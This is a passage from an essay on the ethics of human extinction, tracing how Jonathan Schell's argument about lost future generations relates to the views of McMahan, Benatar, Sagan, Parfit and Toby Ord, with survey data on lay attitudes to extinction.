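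The same reasoning is a problem for some defenders of deterrence. They wanted to spare future generations from Soviet rule, but thought those generations would lose nothing by never existing. Yet Soviet rule would have changed who was born, so hardly anyone in the distant future could have complained of it. If complaints are all that matter, future generations give us almost no more reason to prevent Soviet rule than to prevent extinction.

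Parfit's case refutes the Complainant Requirement, but it doesn't show as much as McMahan wants, because both of its policies lead to future generations. Someone could hold that if people are going to exist either way, it is better for them to be well off, whoever they are, and still see no reason to add people to the world. McMahan reaches his conclusion "by default", having found no other way to resist it, but he doesn't discuss this view.

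In Appendix B of *The Precipice*, his book on the risks to humanity's future, Toby Ord (2020) compares the main theories of how to value future lives. He thinks the person-affecting view is appealing in some cases but leads to conclusions that are hard to accept, particularly about lives that contain more bad than good. If new lives don't count, creating a thousand people to live in agony isn't bad. If new lives count only when they are bad, a future that contains any such lives is worse than no future, however many happy people it also contains.

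Ord also examines views that rank outcomes by average well-being. If we average over everyone who ever lives, another generation improves the world only if its members live better than the average so far. Whether extinction is bad would then depend partly on how well people lived in the past, which seems irrelevant.

Ord concludes that we must prevent extinction even after considering theories that might be indifferent to it. This is reasonable, because an indifferent theory gives no reason against survival as such. Someone half persuaded by Narveson and half by McMahan has a reason to want future generations to exist and no reason to want them not to. But preventing extinction requires sacrifices from people who already exist, and Narveson would count those. So uncertainty between the two views favours survival but doesn't settle how much we should sacrifice for it.

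### Contraception and parenthood

If people should be born for their own sakes, a couple who use contraception seem to deny life to someone who would have been glad to live. Schell invites this objection when he describes the unborn as "severed from existence", which sounds like anti-abortion campaigning.

Schell says that living people should treat one another as brothers and be like parents to the unborn. He gives this parental love the commandment "Be fruitful and multiply", but adds that it "is not the strictly biological one". In his view, the nuclear peril makes everyone a parent of all future generations, including people with no children of their own. He asks them to keep the world in a state where people can be born, which doesn't require anyone to have a larger family.

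This shows what Schell wanted to conclude but doesn't justify it. His reason, that a person would be glad to be alive, applies equally to each child a couple might have had. McMahan fills this gap by pointing out that a reason to create someone need not be strong, and that other reasons may override it, as the wishes of the would-be parents surely can. Weak reasons may still add up over the whole future. If creating a good life mattered only a thousandth as much as saving one, ten billion future lives would matter as much as saving ten million people. Preventing a nuclear war also doesn't force anyone to have a child they don't want.

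Adding up good lives leads to the Repugnant Conclusion that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all live very well. McMahan tries to avoid this by treating quality of life and number of lives as separate values. On his view, the worse life gets, the more extra lives it takes to make up for a further decline, and below a certain level no number is enough. He offers this only as a crude sketch, but it would serve Schell's purpose, since Schell wanted there to be future people but had no interest in maximizing their number.

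### The evils that come with life

Schell speaks of future people being glad they were born, but he recognizes that life would also bring them every kind of suffering. Extinction ends suffering along with everything else, while survival "means disaster—endlessly, as long as life is beset by accident and folly". He argues that we can try to relieve particular evils but can't choose which experiences future people will have, so we must first be willing to give them all of life. He finds models for this acceptance in the Book of Job, in Augustine, and in the marriage vow to love "for better for worse".

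In the London Review of Books, McMahan had accused Schell of conflating two ideas, that being born benefits people and that human existence is good in itself. These ideas have different implications for a future in which most lives are miserable. Such a future would be bad for most of the people in it, so an appeal to their gladness at being born would count against bringing it about. Only the second idea could still favour it. Schell seems to rely on that idea when he writes that parents love unconditionally and just want the child to be. But loving parents sometimes decide against having a child because they expect it to suffer terribly, and wanting a child to exist however badly its life will go hardly seems like love.

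Pro-extinctionists start from the same facts about suffering and conclude that it would be better if mankind died out. The nineteenth-century German pessimist Philipp Mainländer recommended that everyone stop having children. The South African philosopher David Benatar agrees with Schell that missing pleasures are no loss if nobody is deprived of them, but he thinks the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm and that an empty earth is better than a populated one. Benatar wants people to stop having children but rejects killing as a means to extinction. Like Schell, he worries about the misery of the last generation, and he allows that having a few more children might be justified to ease it.

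Schell is more vulnerable to this argument than someone who holds the total view, because he has granted that nobody loses by extinction and so can't reply that the missing happiness is a loss. He can still reject Benatar's asymmetry. If the absence of joy is no loss when nobody is deprived of it, then the absence of pain should be no gain when nobody is spared it, and an empty earth has no advantage.

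That blocks the argument for extinction without giving a reason for survival. McMahan's argument from the miserable child does give one, because it implies that good lives count in favour of a future just as bad lives count against it. But it also implies that survival is worth having only if the good in the future outweighs the evil, and Schell never tries to estimate whether it will. Ord's point about uncertainty helps less here than it did against Narveson, because a pro-extinctionist, unlike someone who is indifferent, has a reason against survival that must also be weighed.

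The philosopher Émile Torres classifies views like these by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On an equivalence view, which Torres holds, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad. On a further-loss view, being extinct is also bad, and on a pro-extinctionist view, being extinct is better than continuing to exist.

Schell doesn't fit neatly into any of these. An equivalence theorist can accept nearly everything he wrote about the despair of a last generation, because watching the end approach is part of the process of going extinct. Torres counts him among the writers who saw that this despair could make extinction worse for those living through it than an ordinary catastrophe. But Schell also insists that people be born for their own sakes, which makes him a further-loss theorist. He is an unusual one because he grants the equivalence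 theorist's strongest premise, that no one can be harmed in an empty world.

The views differ most clearly over a generation that freely and contentedly decides to have no children. On an equivalence view, the species could die out this way without anything bad happening. Schell would have to say that these people failed in their main obligation, and that they owed it to people who, by his own account, would never have missed being born.

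## What Sagan, Parfit and Ord made of the same idea

Schell thought the loss of future generations was worse than the deaths of the living, but he never tried to say how much worse. The astronomer Carl Sagan put a figure on the loss in 1983. A year later, Derek Parfit compared it with the deaths of the living. Toby Ord has since extended the argument from nuclear war to every threat to humanity's future.

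### Sagan's 500 trillion people

Until the nuclear winter studies, several hundred million deaths had seemed a reasonable upper limit for a nuclear war. When the studies suggested that a war could kill everybody, some people said this was only ten times worse. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, replied that they were counting only the people who would die in the war.

He therefore estimated how many people would never be born. He assumed that the population would stay constant, that each person would live about a hundred years, and that humanity would last about ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. He doesn't state the population, but his total implies five billion, slightly more than were then alive:

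5 billion people × (10 million years ÷ 100 years) = 500 trillion people

Sagan estimated that extinction would prevent the lives of 500 trillion future people. That is a million times the death toll of a war that kills 500 million, so he concluded that the stakes were a million times greater for extinction. In expected lives lost, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then be as bad as the certainty of such a war.

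Schell had called the risk of extinction "immeasurably greater" than any other. Sagan's ratio is enormous but finite, so it avoids the problem that every risk of an infinite loss is equally bad. Sagan also wanted less disarmament than Schell. He thought that 500 to 2,000 warheads could set off the climatic catastrophe, and he urged the superpowers to cut their arsenals by more than 90 per cent to get below that level. The remaining weapons could still deter an attack, and if deterrence failed, the war would probably not end the species.

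The exact time span matters little. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, according to a 2021 review of Ord's book in The New York Review of Books. If humans last that long, Sagan's total falls to 50 trillion, still a hundred thousand times the toll of his smaller war. The result depends much more on whether preventing a life is as bad as ending one. Sagan counts the two equally without giving an argument. If people who never exist don't count at all, as Narveson thought, the ratio drops back to ten.

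Sagan gave his figure only "if we are required to calibrate extinction in numerical terms". He also listed other measures of the loss, including culture, science and the significance of our ancestors' lives. These are close to what Schell meant by the common world.

### Parfit's two gaps

On the last pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asks readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population.
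3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Each outcome is worse than the one before. Parfit guessed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", as The New York Review of Books quotes him.

Let D be the badness of everyone's death and F the badness of losing all future generations, and suppose the survivors of the first war eventually rebuild. The gap between peace and the first war, which kills 99% of people, is 0.99D. The gap between the two wars is 0.01D + F, which is larger whenever F is more than 0.98D. So anyone who agrees with Parfit must think losing the future is about as bad as the death of everyone alive, or worse. For the second gap to be "very much greater", F must be many times D, and on Sagan's figures it is a hundred thousand times D.

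Schell used two catastrophes to show that each loss can happen without the other. Parfit's three outcomes show what someone must believe to rank them as Schell did, but not that the belief is true. Parfit argues for that belief from the length of the future. The earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, so human history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. Utilitarians will regret the happiness that extinction would prevent, and people who care more about art, science and moral progress will regret the loss of the highest achievements, which would probably have come later.

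Schell was reluctant to judge mankind by standards like these because he thought they all presuppose that people exist, but Parfit uses them freely. Parfit also does not try to identify a victim of extinction, since he had argued earlier in the book that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

The ranking depends on whether the survivors could rebuild civilisation. In 1984 the surviving one per cent would have been nearly fifty million people. Ord's retelling adds a centuries-long dark age after the war, before the survivors rebuild. If they could never rebuild, the first war would already have destroyed most of what makes the future valuable, and killing the survivors would add much less to the loss.

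Parfit returned to the subject in the third volume of *On What Matters*, in a passage that Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* quotes. He wrote that what matters most now is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival, and that our descendants could end these risks by spreading through the galaxy. Schell had considered escape by spaceship and rejected it.

### Do other people agree with Parfit?

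Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. In the basic version of their experiment, people in Britain compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population and one that kills everyone. The researchers chose 80 per cent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible. They then asked everyone who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order which gap was greater. Only 23 per cent chose the second gap, between 80 per cent dying and everyone dying. This is striking because Parfit's view is easier to accept with 80 per cent dead than with the 99 per cent in his own version. With 80 per cent dead, the second gap is greater whenever F is more than 0.6D.

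Other participants received one of four variations, and the researchers repeated the whole experiment in the United States. The table shows the share of participants who thought the second gap was greater.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
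| It kills people, and survival would lead to a long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

The sterility version tests Schell's worry that a mind "overwhelmed by the thought of the deaths of the billions" would miss the separate loss of future generations. If he was right, more people should notice that loss when nobody dies. The share who noticed it doubled in Britain and rose by ten percentage points in the United States, though the American increase was not quite statistically significant. Most people in both countries still thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80 per cent sterility was greater than the difference between 80 per cent sterility and extinction. Some may have been thinking of the grief of people who could not have children.

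Reminding participants that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future raised the share a good deal, so some people in the basic version may not have thought about recovery. The promise of an excellent future raised it further, which suggests many people care about the future in proportion to how good they expect it to be.

Schubert and colleagues also tested people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of 28 agreed with Parfit. The researchers suggest that this judgment may be what motivates such people. But they recruited the participants through an effective altruism newsletter and related social media groups, where many had probably already come across Parfit's argument.

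In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans and Chinese people about extinction more directly, without using the three outcomes. About two-thirds in each country said extinction within a century would be bad, and most of the rest said neither good nor bad. On average, the Americans thought even a painless extinction would be bad, which is hard to reconcile with an equivalence view. The three reasons they found strongest, all of which Schell gives, were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of the dying.

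Few people, though, treat the stakes as close to a million to one. When Americans ranked eight priorities for society, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought the chance would have to reach 30 per cent for preventing extinction to deserve the highest priority.

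### Ord and the loss of potential

Parfit was Ord's mentor, and Ord starts from his comparison. He then widens the subject to existential risks, a concept he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. These risks threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". In *The Precipice* they include extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and a permanent dystopia, such as a world government that makes revolt impossible through surveillance and indoctrination. Children would still be born under such a government, so Schell's second death would not have happened, but most of what Parfit hoped for would be lost. Unrecoverable collapse also covers a case that Schell tended to overlook, in which the species survives but the common world does not.

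The wider definition helps Ord answer people who think nothing is lost if future generations never exist. In his second chapter, he argues that nearly anything capable of killing everyone could also ruin civilisation for good, and that under almost every plausible moral theory we should spare future people from living in the ruins. This is a good practical answer for war and disease, but it doesn't apply to the sterilisation case, where no later generation lives badly.

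Ord also replies to the puzzle of who loses. When he was young, he sometimes took comfort in the thought that extinction might not be bad, since nobody would be left to suffer. He later recognised this as the reasoning of Epicurus, the Greek philosopher whom Lucretius followed. If Ord stepped into traffic and died, his life would be worse because it would be shorter and have less good in it, even though he would not be there to regret it. Likewise, he thinks extinction is bad because it would cut short the life of humanity.

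On this view, the loss falls on humanity, which already exists, unlike the unborn. Schell could have said the same, since he thought of mankind as something that can die. But humanity enjoys nothing apart from what its members enjoy, and Ord grants that it is not an individual. Anyone who doubts that adding happy people makes the world better can equally doubt that a longer life for humanity does.

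Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, which could reduce the value of even Sagan's 500 trillion people to almost nothing. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the entire future is worth about twenty times as much as the next year. Ord accepts discounting for money but not for happiness or suffering. He argues that applying such a rate to well-being would make it better to spare one person a headache a million years from now than to save a billion people from agony a million years after that.

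Ord doesn't rest his case entirely on future people. An existential catastrophe in this century would probably kill billions of people alive now. It would also end projects that earlier generations began and no single generation could finish, such as the study of nature and the building of a just society. Like Schell, he quotes Burke on the partnership of the generations. When Ord apologised to his parents for being unable to repay them, they told him that people don't repay such a debt but pass it on. He adds that humanity can make amends for past wrongs, including genocide and the destruction of nature, only if it survives.

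Schell used Burke mainly to explain what extinction would destroy, while Ord uses him to argue that we owe it to the dead to prevent human extinction. That duty can't support Parfit's ranking, because what we owe them is the same whether humanity has a thousand years left or a billion. Ord is most confident in the reasons for preventing extinction that concern the present and the future.

He also repeats Schell's argument from humility, and addresses it even to people who expect the future to contain more harm than good.

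Ord is much less worried than Schell about nuclear war. In 2020 he estimated a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years, but only about one in a thousand from nuclear war, which is less than one per cent of the total risk. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty and artificial intelligence that does not share human values at one in ten. These are his own judgments from the evidence, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. He thought nuclear winter was unlikely to cause extinction, partly because New Zealand would probably survive with most of its technology and institutions intact.

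The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objected that Ord's reasoning makes unlimited demands on us. Suppose each century of civilisation is worth V and carries a one in six risk of catastrophe. Humanity can then expect to last six centuries, worth 6V. Cutting the risk to one in twelve raises the expected value to 12V, and removing every man-made risk raises it to about 10,000V. Each improvement makes the next one more valuable, so it seems we are never permitted to stop making sacrifices.

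But these figures assume that the reduction in risk lasts forever. If we halved the risk for this century alone, the expected value would be V for the present century plus an eleven in twelve chance of a future worth 6V, or 6.5V in total. That is a gain of half the value of one century. A vast future justifies vast sacrifices only if the safety they bring lasts a long time. Schell doubted that it could last, because knowledge of the bomb is permanent.

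### What they took from Schell

Only Ord clearly used Schell's book in making the argument. Immediately after Parfit's comparison, he quotes Schell's statement that the generations to come stretch further than the whole past history of the earth, and that extinction now would be "a death in the cradle". Ord's opening pages similarly place present-day humanity in its "earliest infancy". He quotes Schell on the length of the future, but relies on Parfit for the comparison of the two losses.

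Ord also describes the Cold War debate as an earlier form of his own subject. He writes that philosophers then discussed these questions as "nuclear ethics", and that the conversation faded when the Cold War ended. This may help explain why later writers seldom start from Schell, whose argument belonged to a debate specifically about nuclear weapons.

Sagan knew of *The Fate of the Earth*, since he mentions it near the start of the article that contains his calculation. The calculation comes seventeen pages later, and he cites nobody for it. He thanks more than thirty people for discussing the article or reading a draft, but Schell is not among them. The step from deaths to missing generations could have come from Schell, but the estimate needs only a population, a lifespan and a figure from evolutionary biology.

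Parfit's argument resembles Schell's and came later, but it is not established that Schell influenced him. Schell's essays appeared two years before *Reasons and Persons*, and both men compared the few thousand years of civilisation with an immense future. The New York Review's reviewer says that philosophers "soon" took up the point Schell and Sagan had raised, but offers no evidence that Parfit got it from either of them. Parfit could have found it elsewhere, such as in Sidgwick, whom he cites. The astronomer Ernst Öpik had also written in 1973 of "thousands of future generations" who would never be born. McMahan's 1986 essay draws on both Schell and Parfit, but it appeared after Parfit's book.

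Not all histories of the idea mention Schell. Torres discusses him, but Hear This Idea's summary of the historian Thomas Moynihan's work goes from Sidgwick to Öpik, Sagan and Parfit without mentioning him. Schubert and colleagues credit the three outcomes to Parfit and do not cite Schell's book, although one of their variations closely resembles the sterilisation case he had described thirty-seven years earlier.
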